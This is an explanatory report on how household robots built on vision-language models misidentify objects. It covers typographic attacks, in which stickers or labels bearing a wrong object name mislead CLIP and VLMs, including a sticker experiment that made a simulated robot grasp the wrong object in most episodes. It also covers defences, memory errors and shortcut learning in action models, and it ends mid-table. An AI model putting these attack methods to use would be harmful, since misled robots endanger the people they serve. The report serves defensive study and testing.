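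This makes blurring a strong first choice, although the software has to run the text detector on every image. The words were added digitally, and a detector may miss small letters that curve around a can.

The blur has to make the text unreadable. *QuISE* (Lu, Yin and Huang, 2026) compared ten ways of altering misleading text added to 600 image-question pairs, using two VLMs. The text had lowered average accuracy from 88.9% to 57.1%. Mild blur, lower contrast, a new font, slight rotation and lower resolution raised it to only 64.6% on average, because the words usually remained legible. Deleting the text, covering it or changing its meaning raised accuracy to 86.6%.

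Deleting text causes problems when the answer depends on it, so QuISE replaces words instead. The VLM identifies the text that might affect its answer, and the software makes two copies of the image, each with different irrelevant words in place of that text. If the VLM gives the same valid answer for both copies, QuISE uses that answer. Otherwise it keeps the answer for the original image. On the handwritten labels from SCAM, the sticky-note test described earlier, this raised Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy from 89.7% to 98.6% and InternVL3.5's from 78.7% to 95.6%. Across all the attacks and four VLMs, it corrected 68% to 75% of the errors that the text had caused and made about 1% of the previously correct answers wrong.

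QuISE kept about 80% of Qwen2.5-VL's performance on questions that require reading, compared with about 40% when the software made only one edited copy and always used the answer from that copy. Its safeguard depends on the two edited copies producing different answers when the text was needed. That could fail on the shelf if the VLM can't tell two plain cans apart but tends to choose the one on the left. With irrelevant words on both cans, it would choose the left can twice, and QuISE would accept that answer even if the original labels had pointed to the can on the right.

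Blanking out everything outside the object's mask is simpler, and it removes nearby objects as well as neighbouring labels. The closest evidence is that cropping the COVAR pictures raised CLIP's accuracy by 2.6 percentage points, but this gives only a rough idea of the benefit because cropping isn't the same as masking. A bad mask could cut off the nozzle, and a flat grey surround is unusual for an encoder trained on web photographs. The builder should run the background tests with and without the mask before adopting it.

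A vision-only encoder such as DINOv2 can provide a second check. It learned without captions, so it can't compare a picture with the word "hairspray", and the robot would need reference photographs of the owner's can. The evidence that this check would help is indirect. In Liu and colleagues' experiment with repeated words, CLIP's similarities became misleading, while DINOv2's remained useful for finding the text-carrying heads. This suggests that two different objects bearing the same word are less likely to get a high similarity score from DINOv2 than from CLIP. It doesn't show that DINOv2 can distinguish two similar spray cans, and a product with new packaging might no longer match its old photograph.

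### When the printed text is the best evidence

All of these defences assume that the robot can recognise the object without its label, which isn't true for some household objects. Salt and sugar may be in matching jars, two medicines may come in the same white box, and a cleaner may come in the same shape of bottle as a harmless product. The printed name is then the best evidence in an ordinary photograph, and suppressing it can cause the mistake the defence is supposed to prevent.

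To measure how much reading ability Dyslexify removes, Hufe and colleagues tested the encoders on matching pictures of single words to the right word in a list. With the shorter lists, the smallest encoder's accuracy fell from 55.5% to 25.0%, and the largest one's from 74.8% to 54.5%. They advise against using the altered encoders where reading helps. Liu and colleagues acknowledge the same loss but leave measuring it to future work, and the July paper reports no separate reading score. A loss of 1% on clean images therefore doesn't mean a robot would lose only 1% of its ability to choose between two medicines.

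The invented scores from the sticker test show the trade-off. With correct labels, the hairspray scores 0.27 and the disinfectant 0.23. Suppose a perfect defence fixes the disinfectant's score at 0.26, its score with a blank sticker, whatever is printed on the can. A HAIRSPRAY sticker then no longer raises the disinfectant's score, but the hairspray's lead with correct labels shrinks from 0.04 to 0.01. If the defence also lowers the hairspray's score by 0.02, because its own label had been helping, the robot fetches the disinfectant even though both cans are correctly labelled.

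Whether to ignore text depends on how often labels mislead and how much the objects' appearance reveals. Let a be the robot's accuracy from appearance alone, r its accuracy from truthful text, and m the share of labels that are misleading. If the robot trusts the text and a misleading label always fools it, its accuracy is (1 − m)r. Ignoring text is better only when

m > 1 − a/r

Suppose r is 98%. For a spray can and a towel, a might be 97%, so ignoring text improves accuracy once more than about 1% of labels are misleading. For salt and sugar in matching jars, a is about 50%, so nearly half of the labels would have to be misleading before ignoring text helped. The calculation treats all errors as equally harmful, but it shows why a single setting for the whole house would be a poor choice.

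A better approach is to read the text separately and compare it with the object's appearance. One program scores the object with its text muted or covered, another transcribes the label, and ordinary software compares the two results. If the appearance score included the text, a HAIRSPRAY sticker on the disinfectant would count twice, once by raising the match score and again when the robot reads it. Muting and blurring are therefore still useful, as long as the robot keeps an unaltered image for reading.

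| Appearance without text | Printed text | Response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fits hairspray | HAIRSPRAY | Accept the can |
| Fits hairspray | DISINFECTANT | Look for further evidence |
| Fits both cans equally | HAIRSPRAY on one can | Use the text to choose |
| Fits hairspray | Nothing readable | Move closer or turn the can |
| Fits a towel | HAIRSPRAY | Reject the towel |

*Reading ≠ Seeing* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 VLMs and reports that they read text in images with near-perfect accuracy, although they were poor at recognising font styles. Small print on a curved or partly hidden label will be harder. A dedicated text-recognition program only transcribes, so it won't obey a command printed on the package.

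A single encoder might supply both kinds of evidence. *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* tested its encoder on ImageNet pictures with the name of another class written on them. The embedding could represent either the pictured object or the written word, depending on the instruction. A robot could request both embeddings and compare them, although the test did not use household labels.

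Asking a VLM to do the whole comparison itself is less promising. Lu and colleagues tested a defence that prompted the VLM to inspect any suspicious text or logos and then use what it found to answer the question. This corrected only 19% to 29% of the errors caused by misleading text, and it made 2% to 13% of the previously correct answers wrong. Keeping the transcription and the appearance score separate also gives a tester a record of which one caused an error.

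When the text on an object conflicts with its appearance, the robot can't assume that the text is wrong, as the refilled bottle marked WATER showed. A barcode or another view may help identify the original product, but neither can reveal what somebody has poured into the container since.

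## Following a wrong label through the robot's memory to its grasp

A wrong match score does harm only when the robot acts on it. A modular robot turns the score into a label, stores the label on a map, and later sends its arm to the labeled location. In May 2026, Iranmanesh and Liu traced one kind of mistake through all these steps in simulation, using the modified HomeRobot pipeline. A sticker with the requested object's name on it led the robot to pick up the wrong object in 40 of 59 episodes.

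### The sticker experiment

In each episode, the robot starts in a furnished home and has to find a named object, pick it up, carry it to a piece of furniture and put it down. The crop that CLIP matches best to the request gets the target's label if it scores above 0.28. Iranmanesh and Liu left the real object in place and added one sticker printed with the object's name. They put the sticker on a flat surface along the robot's expected route, closer to the starting point than the real object. It was at camera height and faced the direction the robot would come from.

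This placement gave the sticker a large advantage because the robot labels objects as it sees them, without waiting to compare every candidate in the home. If the robot saw the sticker first, the sticker needed to score above 0.28 but didn't need to outscore the real object.

Most HomeRobot episodes can't show a sticker's effect because the robot fails them even without one. In 1,199 episodes without a sticker, it failed to find the object in 860, to pick it up in 159, and to reach the destination in 121. It failed only at putting the object down in 49 and completed the task in 10. Iranmanesh and Liu tested the sticker in these last two groups, a total of 59 episodes.

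| Result without the sticker | Episodes | Wrong-object grasps with the sticker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Completed the task | 10 | 7 (70.0%) |
| Failed only at putting the object down | 49 | 33 (67.3%) |
| Both groups | 59 | 40 (67.8%) |

In the 7 episodes, the robot also delivered the wrong object to the destination. In the 33, it carried the wrong object there but failed to put it down, as it had failed with the right object. In the remaining 19, it behaved as it had without the sticker. Iranmanesh and Liu conclude that a poor view of the sticker kept its score below the threshold in those episodes.

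The wrong object was the sticker itself in 37 of the 40 cases. In the other three, it was a knife in front of a partly hidden sticker. Detic had outlined the knife correctly, but CLIP received the whole rectangle around it, including the printed word behind it. TidyBot made the same kind of error when it named something in the background. Blanking out everything outside the object's outline would probably have prevented the three knife grasps, but not the other 37.

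The experiment therefore didn't test a misleading label on a real product. A HAIRSPRAY sticker on the disinfectant might mislead CLIP more than a sticker alone, because the image would include the shape of a spray can as well as the word.

### Why no threshold kept the stickers out

In runs without stickers, real targets scored between 0.28 and 0.30. Every successful sticker scored above 0.28, so any threshold low enough to accept all the real targets also accepts all the successful stickers. A threshold of 0.29 might reject some stickers, but it would also reject some targets.

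Iranmanesh and Liu overstate their case in calling 0.28 the only workable threshold. Other objects scored at most 0.25, so 0.26 or 0.27 would also have separated them from the real targets, though it might have accepted more stickers. They also predict that the robot couldn't identify its target at all with a threshold above 0.30. But they describe CLIP as replacing Detic's label only when the score passes the threshold. If Detic's label otherwise stands, a very high threshold would restore the original HomeRobot, which does find some objects.

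The paper also argues that a sticker can't score much higher than the real object because CLIP compares both with the same word, but this doesn't follow, since the two images are different. In Balakrishnan and colleagues' tests with another encoder, images of large, legible text had an average similarity of about 0.41 to the same words. Iranmanesh and Liu don't report the stickers' scores. If stickers typically scored 0.35, a builder could treat unusually high scores as a warning sign, but if they scored between 0.28 and 0.30, the score alone couldn't distinguish them from real targets. Repeating the experiment and recording the scores, as well as whether they passed the threshold, would show whether such a warning could work.

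### How a label stays on the map

HomeRobot's map builds on a design that Chaplot, Gandhi and colleagues developed for robots that search for furniture and other large objects (*Object Goal Navigation using Goal-Oriented Semantic Exploration*, 2020). The map is a stack of grids, one for each kind of object, plus others for obstacles and explored areas. Every cell starts at zero. Each time the recogniser labels an object, the software marks the object's cells in the grid for that label and combines the new marks with the old ones. If any cell in the target's grid is above zero, the robot heads for it. Otherwise it keeps exploring.

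Suppose the software combines marks by keeping the larger value. Let d_t(x) be 1 if image t puts the target's label in cell x, and 0 otherwise. The map is then

m_t(x) = max(m_{t−1}(x), d_t(x))

Once a cell reaches 1, it stays there, so one false label marks it permanently, even if later images don't produce that label. If each image had an independent 1% chance of adding a false label, the chance of at least one in 100 images would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Successive images look alike, so their errors aren't independent and the true figure would be lower. Still, a recogniser that rarely mislabels a single image can often make at least one error during a search.

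In *HomeRobot*, by Yenamandra, Khanna and colleagues (2023), each request also names the furniture where the object starts, and the robot heads for an object only if its label shares a cell with that furniture. If the request names the table, this rule should exclude a sticker on the sofa but not one on the table. Iranmanesh and Liu placed stickers on tables, chairs and floors, but they don't discuss whether this rule affected their results.

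In several episodes, the robot labelled the sticker early, explored for several more seconds, and then returned to pick it up. In all 40 cases, it went to the stored location and grasped without checking the label again. Iranmanesh and Liu propose but did not test three safeguards: confirming a label from several views, treating crops that contain text as unreliable, and running the recogniser again just before the grasp.

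Their observations show that the robot didn't check again, but not that checking would have helped. The sticker was still in view during the grasp, so the same encoder might well have scored it above 0.28 again. Checking again with the same recogniser is more useful when the label was wrong from only one angle.

Other robots with maps show the same limit. *WildOS* (2026) describes a search robot that gathers evidence from many viewpoints, which removes isolated errors. The remaining failures occur mainly when the model misidentifies an object from one viewpoint after another. A false label wastes that robot's travel but doesn't trigger a grasp. In *One Map to Find Them All* (2024), checking detections against the map's accumulated beliefs reduced the detector's false-positive rate by 7.1%, so most false detections probably remained.

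A label can also become wrong when somebody moves the object. If the robot returns and doesn't see it, the object may be gone or the recogniser may have missed it. Shrote, Kannapiran and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Is Not Ground Truth*, tested this on a Spot robot that used a VLM to check its memories. Looking again from nearby often gave the same result. In some matched tests, the VLM produced exactly the same pattern of results for an object that was present but missed as for one the researchers had removed.

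Their solution keeps the memory but stops using it as a destination after one failed check. A second failure counts as new evidence only if the robot has moved at least half a metre or turned at least 20 degrees, and a later confirmed sighting restores the memory as a destination. In all three test situations, a version that kept no record of earlier failures headed for an outdated location, while the new version explored elsewhere. The test was very small, and it covered only the choice of destination because an operator drove the robot to the places it chose. The method should help when somebody has moved the hairspray, but it wouldn't help against a sticker that makes the VLM mislabel an object, because every new look would count as a confirmed sighting.

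Removing the memory would be a poor fix for wrong labels. With Detic as the recogniser, HomeRobot's map-based search found the object in 28.7% of episodes, and a learned search policy found it in 21.9%. Yenamandra and colleagues think the map helped with small objects that Detic often misclassified. A map that stored the image crop, score and time behind each label would keep this benefit and let the robot re-examine doubtful entries.

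Even a correct label may not lead the robot to the correct can. HomeRobot sums its map over height, so the planner works with a flat grid of 5 cm cells. If the hairspray stood on one shelf and the disinfectant stood under it on the shelf directly below, both would occupy the same cells. The robot would have to tell them apart again when it arrived.

### How far the 67.8% applies

Iranmanesh and Liu call their success rate an exact figure because they tested every episode that met their criteria. That is true of those 59 episodes with those stickers. To estimate the rate in similar episodes, a reader has to treat the 59 as a sample. The 95% Wilson interval, a standard range for a proportion, is

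[p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

The 95% confidence interval for p = 40/59, with n = 59 and z = 1.96, runs from about 55% to 78%. For the 7 of 10 fully successful episodes, it runs from about 40% to 89%, so the difference between 70.0% and 67.3% could easily be chance. The uncertainty is probably larger than these intervals suggest, because the formula treats every episode as independent, but HomeRobot's validation episodes come from only 12 simulated homes.

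Iranmanesh and Liu left out 121 episodes in which the robot picked up the right object but then failed to reach the destination. They did this because they wanted to study delivery, but they count an attack as successful when the robot picks up the wrong object. Including these episodes would have tripled the sample to 180 and narrowed the interval by more than 40%.

According to the paper, the stickers were also placed to maximise visibility, although viewing angles weren't controlled and the stickers' appearance wasn't optimised. A label in a random place, or one that the robot saw after the real object, would probably mislead it less often.

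The experiment included no neutral sticker, such as a blank one or one with an unrelated word. Other objects scored at most 0.25 in runs without stickers, so an object with a blank sticker would probably also have stayed below the threshold. The printed name is therefore the likely cause, but a test with a neutral sticker would have measured how much of the effect came from the word.

HomeRobot's simulator makes grasping too easy because it attaches an object to the gripper if the arm gets within 0.8 metres, without modelling contact. When Yenamandra and colleagues tried a stricter test, the arm reached the object 79% of the time, but only 47% of the time without hitting something. Their physical robot looks for a raised part with free space on both sides for its fingers. A sticker lying flat on a table has no such part, so many of the 37 sticker grasps might have visibly failed on a real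 robot. A misleading label on a spray can is more worrying, because the robot can easily grasp the can.

### Whether the original robot would be fooled

Iranmanesh and Liu added the CLIP stage to HomeRobot to represent other robots, so the original system may not have the weakness they tested. They also report that they misled EmbCLIP, a navigation system that other researchers built, but give no success rate.

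It isn't clear whether the runs without stickers included the added CLIP stage. The results closely match those that Yenamandra and colleagues published for the original robot. The table shows the share of episodes in which the robot completed each stage.

| Stage | Original robot, correct outlines and names | Original robot, Detic | Iranmanesh and Liu, no sticker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Found the object | 54.1% | 28.7% | 28.3% |
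| Picked it up | 48.5% | 15.2% | 15.0% |
| Reached the destination | 31.5% | 5.3% | 4.9% |
| Put it down | 5.1% | 0.4% | 0.8% |

Either the runs without stickers used Detic alone, or adding CLIP made little difference to them. If they used Detic alone, some changes in behaviour could have come from CLIP rather than from the sticker. But that can't explain much of the result, because the robot picked up the sticker or the object in front of it in all 40 cases.

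Iranmanesh and Liu say that printed words can't mislead Detic because it doesn't use a joint embedding of images and text. Detic's own paper contradicts this explanation. Zhou, Girdhar and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Twenty-thousand Classes using Image-level Supervision*, describe a detector that turns each region into a list of numbers f and scores it against every class name:

s = W f

Each row of W is CLIP's text embedding of one class name. Training leaves these rows fixed and adjusts the detector so that a region's numbers match the embedding of its name. Regions and names therefore share an embedding space.

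Detic doesn't use CLIP's image encoder, though, which contains the attention heads that carry printed words to the match score. Detic is trained on images with boxes or class labels, whereas another detector, ViLD, is trained to reproduce CLIP's image embeddings. Detic also works with word embeddings from FastText, a language-only model. On classes for which it had no training boxes, it scored 19.2 with FastText's embeddings and 24.9 with CLIP's text embeddings, on the usual 100-point detection scale.

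Detic may therefore be less sensitive to printed words than CLIP, but its design doesn't guarantee this. Some of its training pictures may show packaged goods with their names on them, which could teach it to use printed text. Running the unmodified robot with the same stickers in the same 59 episodes would have tested the claim and shown how much of the problem came from the added CLIP stage.

### When one model loses another's description

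Labels can also go wrong between two parts of the robot without any misleading text. *CLARO* (Kim, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot arm that retrieves objects from cluttered tables. One VLM, Gemini 3.1 Pro, plans the actions and lists the visible objects with their names, descriptions and positions. The software matches the planner's phrase for an object to an entry on the list and passes that entry's position to SAM 3, which outlines the object for the gripper.

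To test whether it matters that one model does both jobs, Kim and colleagues gave the naming to a smaller model, Molmo 2-8B. The planner, SAM 3 and the 600 simulated episodes stayed the same. The table shows how often the robot located the requested object. High clutter means less than 40% of that object was visible.

| Clutter | Gemini names the objects | Molmo names the objects |
| --- | --- | --- |
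| Low | 88.2% | 77.2% |
| High | 86.3% | 71.6% |

Failures roughly doubled, from 11.8% to 22.8% in low clutter and from 13.7% to 28.4% in high clutter. In one example, Molmo shortened "coffee can with MASTER written on it" to "blue can". The shorter name was accurate but omitted the printed text that distinguished this can from others nearby. On the shelf, a naming model could list both the hairspray and the disinfectant as "spray can", and the planner's request for "the can marked HAIRSPRAY" would then fit both entries equally well.

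Kim and colleagues attribute the drop to the loss of a shared vocabulary. But Molmo may also be worse at recognising or locating objects, and the experiment can't separate the two causes. Using another model as capable as Gemini for the naming would be a fairer test. The drops of 11.0 and 14.7 percentage points are the effect of this particular replacement, and different wording may explain only part of them.

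They also don't report how many extra wrong-object grasps followed. The benchmark's success rate wouldn't reveal them, because the robot drops everything it grasps into a basket and succeeds if the target ends up there, even if it put the wrong can in first. This may be why the full system retrieved the target in 89.5% of low-clutter episodes but located it in only 88.2%. The difference was larger for an older system, OWG, which retrieved the target in 83.3% and located it in 76.1%. A household test should count every wrong object the robot picks up before the right one.

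One way to reduce such errors is to pass along a reference to the object itself instead of a new description. Kim and colleagues do this for the last step. After SAM 3 outlines the object, the planner directs the gripper to it by the outline's number. Unlike HomeRobot's map labels, these numbers expire after every grasp or push, so the robot has to locate the object again before it acts.

### Finding where an error began

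If a robot brings the disinfectant instead of the hairspray, a log of each step narrows down the cause, which the final grasp alone won't reveal.

| What the log contains | Likely source of the error |
| --- | --- |
| No outlined region for the hairspray | Detector |
| A hairspray region with a score below the threshold | Match score or threshold |
| A disinfectant crop that includes the hairspray's label | Cropping |
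| A correct label from before somebody moved the cans | Outdated map |
| The right place on the map, but the neighbouring can in the gripper | Location or grasp |
| A detailed request matched to the name "spray can" | Transfer between models |

The builder can then correct one step at a time and run the task again. Yenamandra and colleagues did this on a large scale by replacing Detic's output with the simulator's correct outlines and names. The map-based robot then picked up about 90% of the objects it found, compared with 53% when it used Detic. But even with perfect recognition, it completed only 5.1% of the tasks.

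## Testing robots that turn images and words directly into movement

When a modular robot brings disinfectant by mistake, a tester may find the wrong label in its log. A vision-language-action model (VLA) may leave no such label, because it may output only numbers that specify how the hand should move and when the gripper should close. The network may represent the disinfectant internally, but it doesn't have to output the object's name before the arm moves. A tester therefore has to change the scene or the request and watch where the hand goes.

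### How a robot can succeed without using the words

Many VLAs learn by imitation. People steer a robot through each task many times, and training adjusts the network until it reproduces their movements. Suppose the demonstrations come from two shelves. On the bathroom shelf, the hairspray always stands on the left and the request is always "hairspray". On the kitchen shelf, the disinfectant always stands on the right and the request is always "disinfectant". A network could reproduce every demonstration in any of these ways:

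- Grounding: find the named can in the image and reach for it.
- Scene shortcut: recognise the shelf and make the usual movement for that shelf.
- Instruction shortcut: recognise the request and make the usual movement for that request.

The names of the two shortcuts come from *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026). All three rules produce the same movements on these shelves, so a perfect score there can't show which one the network learned.

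Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, explain the scene shortcut with information theory. Let v be the image, ℓ the instruction and a the movement. The information that the instruction and the movement share, once the image is known, is

I(ℓ; a | v) = H(ℓ | v) − H(ℓ | a, v) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

H(ℓ | v) is the uncertainty about the instruction that remains after seeing the image. It is zero in the example because each shelf has only one request, so the words can't improve the prediction of the movement. *APT* (2026) shows that if H(ℓ | v) is at most ε, the best network that ignores the words has a loss at most ε higher than the best network that uses them. Ignoring the words is also simpler, so training tends to produce networks that ignore them.

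The instruction shortcut has a similar cause. In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) point out that if an instruction always goes with nearly the same movement, a network can look up the movement from the instruction and use the image only for small adjustments.

Most of the tests below use LIBERO, a set of 40 simulated tabletop tasks in four groups. *RoboFollow* (Guo, Xie et al., 2026) calculates that the average uncertainty about the task, once the scene is known, is only 0.88 bits. Nearly all of that comes from one group, LIBERO-Goal, whose ten tasks share a scene and contribute (10/40) × log₂ 10 ≈ 0.83 bits. In the other groups, the scene alone almost always determines the task.

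Lian and colleagues trained a VLA on images alone to see how well a robot could do without instructions. It succeeded in 44.6% of trials on 24 simulated tasks from another benchmark, RoboCasa, compared with 47.8% for a version trained with instructions. On the three LIBERO groups with one task per scene, it scored between 86.0% and 99.6%. On LIBERO-Goal it scored 9.8%, about what it would get by choosing one of the ten tasks at random. The results show that a robot can succeed at many of these tasks without instructions, but they don't show that ordinary VLAs ignore instructions, because this one never received any.

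### Taking away the target or the instruction

*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, October 2025) tested VLAs trained in the usual way. One task was to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. When the researchers replaced the bottle with a can of soup, the robot picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle, the robot still reached for the bottle's usual place. When they replaced the instruction with "fdsgfdsgsd", the robot made almost the same movement as before.

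These demonstrations are striking, but they are individual examples without failure rates. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, describes similar failures and cautions that these failures alone don't establish memorisation.

The benchmark's scores for changed instructions were also faulty. Chen and colleagues found that the released code gave the robot the original instruction but judged it on the new task. After they corrected this, π0.5 completed between 11% and 53% of the trials that asked for a new task, depending on the group, and GR00T N1.7 completed between 9% and 51%. Both had completed at least 89% of trials in every group with the original tasks. Performance therefore still fell when the task changed, but by less than the original scores suggested. If the demonstration with the nonsense instruction used the same code, the robot may have received the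 original instruction there too.

Later experiments provide better evidence about what happens when the instruction is missing or irrelevant. In *When Vision Overrides Language* (February 2026), Fang, Feng and colleagues gave three ordinary VLAs no instruction. OpenVLA-OFT still completed 69.1% of the LIBERO tasks, π0.5 completed 51.7% and π0 completed 18.5%. In *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026), Jiang, Cao and colleagues replaced the instruction with an unrelated sentence. On LIBERO-Object, where the tasks differ in which item to fetch, π0.5's success fell from 98.2% to 64.9%. The instruction clearly affected the result, but in about two-thirds of the trials the robot still fetched the usual item without being asked for it.

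### Asking for something else in the same scene

A stricter test changes the object named in the instruction but keeps the scene the same. Fang and colleagues wrote 50 such tasks and recorded which objects the gripper touched. The robot sometimes touched both objects in one trial.

| Model | Touched the requested object | Touched the scene's usual object |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 83.6% |
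| π0 | 28.8% | 63.0% |
| π0.5 | 30.8% | 65.6% |

In one group of tasks, the researchers also removed the usual object. The models then touched the requested object in 64.4% of trials on average, up from 39.0%, and their success rate doubled to 40.0%. So some of the failures came from a bias toward the familiar object rather than an inability to reach the new one.

Jiang and colleagues found the same preference on real robots. When they asked for a different visible object, π0.5 went for that object in 10.8% of trials and for the original target in 80.8%. GR00T N1.7 went for the new object in 4.2% and the original in 94.2%. Yet simple classifiers could accurately identify the newly requested object from the models' internal numbers. A tester who finds the word "disinfectant" represented inside a VLA therefore still doesn't know whether the word will affect where the arm goes.

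### When the words recall a place

A robot can also respond to the words and still choose the wrong object. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (April 2026) tested this with a red and a blue object, one above the other. GR00T-N1.6 took the correct object in 100% of trials when the instruction gave its position, but in 5% when the instruction gave its colour, below the 50% expected from guessing.

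A robot that ignored the words and always took the same object would be right for one colour and wrong for the other, so its scores for the two colours would add up to about 100%. But GR00T-N1.6 scored only 5% for each. During training, "red" had been paired with a downward movement, but in the test the red object was on top, and the word seems to have triggered the old movement. Other models failed differently. For example, π0.5 scored 70% for red and 35% for blue, and often stopped before reaching anything.

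In November 2026, Zhang and colleagues separated the two shortcuts more carefully in six VLAs. They chose LIBERO-Object scenes in which the requested object was neither where it had stood in training nor at the scene's usual target location, and those two locations also differed. OpenVLA-OFT and TurboVLA closed the gripper at the usual target location in every trial, and SmolVLA did so in 167 of 200. The π models mostly went to where the requested object had stood in training: π0 in 197 of 200 trials, π0-FAST in 191 and π0.5 in 157.

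The researchers then kept the instruction the same but swapped the positions of the requested object and another object. Five of the six models never closed the gripper on the requested object. The sixth, π0.5, did so in 42 of 200 trials and went to the object's old position in 121. Yet attention from the object's name in the instruction to the part of the image showing its new position was 6.4 times the image average, averaged over nine moved objects.

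To find out whether π0.5 used that information, Zhang and colleagues blocked two routes by which the instruction can affect the movement. One route runs through the network's image tokens, which take in information from the object's name and feed into the part that generates movement. The other runs directly from the instruction to the movement part. With both routes open, the robot reached the moved object in 29 of 200 trials, by a stricter count excluding ambiguous cases. Blocking the image route reduced this to 0, and blocking the direct route raised it to 64. π0.5 can therefore locate the named object and use its location, but the direct route often sends the hand to the object's old place. With objects in their usual places, blocking the direct route made almost no difference, because both routes led to the same object.

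This is much stronger evidence than the attention measurements alone, but it comes from five simulated tasks and one model. It also conflicts with Jiang and colleagues' finding that π0.5 went for the original target in 86.5% of LIBERO-Object trials after they changed the request. Zhang and colleagues saw π0.5 go to the scene's usual place in only 36 of 200 trials (18%).

The choice of scenes probably explains some of this. If the disinfectant used to stand where the hairspray is now, both shortcuts lead to the hairspray, and the result looks like a scene shortcut. Zhang and colleagues excluded such scenes. However, π0.5 went for a third object in at most 0.5% of Jiang and colleagues' trials, and overlapping positions can't easily explain that. The two groups may have used versions of π0.5 that were trained differently, so a builder should test the exact version installed on the robot.

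A robot can also move smoothly and responsively while relying on a shortcut. In nine trials, Chen and colleagues put another object in the target's usual place and then shifted it by 10 cm. Each time, π0.5 adjusted its reach and picked up the wrong object.

### Proposed remedies

Researchers have tried changing the demonstrations, strengthening the effect of the instruction, and treating its two routes separately. The tests in this table differ, so the gains aren't directly comparable.

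| Remedy | Measure | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paired demonstrations (Chen and colleagues) | Success at new positions, real arm | 7.5% | 87.5% |
| Guidance without retraining (Fang and colleagues) | Requested object touched, simulation | 30.8% | 40.5% |
| Guidance with a separate image-only model (Fang and colleagues) | Requested object touched, simulation | 30.8% | 46.3% |
| LangForce training (Lian and colleagues) | Success in unfamiliar simulated scenes | 55.2% | 66.5% |
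| Separate routes (Zhang and colleagues) | Success with moved objects, simulation | 16.6% | 40.8% |

Chen and colleagues paired demonstrations that have the same instruction but different layouts and therefore need different movements. The network can then no longer get the movement from the instruction alone. With s and s′ for the two scenes and a and a′ for the correct movements, the training loss for a pair is

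L(s, ℓ, a) + L(s′, ℓ, a′)

On the real arm, every version trained on 400 demonstrations. The standard version succeeded at new positions in 3 of 40 trials, compared with 30 when the layouts were varied and 35 when the version trained on matched pairs. The layouts also have to look different to the camera. When the researchers mirrored simulated scenes from front to back, the main landmarks stayed in similar parts of the image, and success on the original tasks fell from 94% to 24%.

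With this method, the robot learns only the distinctions that vary in the demonstrations. In one group of tasks, every training instruction named a bowl, and the retrained robot still picked up the bowl when the researchers named another object. For the shelf, the demonstrations should include both cans in varied positions, with instructions that name each can in turn.

Fang and colleagues' guidance needs no new demonstrations. The software predicts one movement with the instruction and another without it, then exaggerates the difference:

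a = a_without + ω (a_with − a_without)

If the robot would move 4 cm left without an instruction and 1 cm left when asked for the disinfectant, then with left as negative and ω set to 1.5, guidance gives −4 + 1.5 × 3 = 0.5, or half a centimetre to the right. Guidance strengthens the instruction's effect on the movement, which helps if the instruction shifts the hand towards the correct object but not if it shifts the hand towards an old location. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, guidance cut the number of times π0.5 reached a moved can of soup from 21 to 5 in 50 trials. It also lowered success on the original LIBERO tasks from 96.7% to 87.7%.

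Zhang and colleagues therefore adjust the two routes separately. π0.5 starts with random numbers and refines them into a movement over several steps, adding a correction v at each step. Their software recalculates v with each route blocked to find how much the route through the image (v_g) and the direct route (v_d) contribute. It then uses

v + 5v_g − v_d

This strengthens the route through the image and removes the direct route's contribution. Success on the original tasks fell only slightly, to 95.2%, but each prediction took about 50% longer. The method also depends on the model finding the named object. It didn't help with barbecue sauce, whose name drew little attention to the right part of the image. When the request changed but the scene stayed the same, success rose only from 29.6% to 34.3%.

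LangForce changes the training objective to reward movements that carry information about the instruction beyond what the image reveals. Guo and colleagues tested it in scenes where the instruction was needed to choose the task. They also tested a form of guidance that exaggerates the difference between predictions made with and without the instruction. LangForce did no better than the ordinary version when objects changed places, and worse when instructions combined familiar words in new ways. At the stronger of two settings, guidance cut π0.5's score for choosing the right object or action in familiar scenes from 93.6% to 43.6%. Guo and colleagues think this happens because the prediction without the instruction is only a guess in an ambiguous scene, so exaggerating the difference adds noise.

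They also tried a better vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-4B, which answered 19 of 20 questions about the scene correctly, but a VLA built on it chose correctly in only 6.3% of cases when the objects changed places. A model's ability to answer questions about the two cans is therefore poor evidence that a robot built on it will pick up the right one. The choice of model still matters. According to *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026), replacing only SmolVLA's vision-language model changed how easily the VLA relied on visual cues.

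### Robot models in late 2026

The models researchers can download now do well on familiar tasks, even when the instructions are reworded. In October 2026, *LIBERO-Pro2.0* reported that π0.5 succeeded in 93.3% of trials with the original wording and the same percentage with a paraphrase. GR00T N1.7's success rate fell from 90.4% with the original wording to 88.8% with a paraphrase, and MolmoAct2's fell from 97.2% to 94.6%. But a paraphrased instruction requires the same movement as the original, so a robot using either shortcut could pass.

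Performance is worse when the instruction calls for a new action. In a small test on a real robot, Guo and colleagues found that π0.5 succeeded in 20 of 40 trials with instructions from its training and in 6 of 40 with new instructions about the same objects. The new tasks may also have been harder, since the two sets weren't matched. In *RoboIRG-Bench*, Akelijiang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that the success rate of a version of π0.5 with added memory also fell, from 45.8% to 29.8%, when the instruction used words such as "it" for something mentioned earlier.

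A person may also be unable to correct such a robot mid-task. *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (2026) found that current VLAs, including some designed to follow instructions better, were poor at following instructions about how to carry out a task.

Most of these tests use models fine-tuned on a narrow set of tasks, which encourages shortcuts. Broader training may reduce these shortcuts. Guo and colleagues note that π0.7, the successor to π0.5, reportedly follows instructions better because of more varied data and more detailed context. For commercial robots, overall success rates such as the one reported for Helix 2.5 do not show whether the robot relies on shortcuts.

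### The minimum test

A builder can test for both shortcuts by making four changes. Suppose the robot learned on the two shelves described earlier and is tested on the bathroom shelf. The table shows where the hand should go and where each shortcut would send it.

| Change | Correct response | Scene shortcut | Instruction shortcut |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Swap the target: hairspray in the middle, disinfectant on the left, "hairspray" | Middle | Left | Left |
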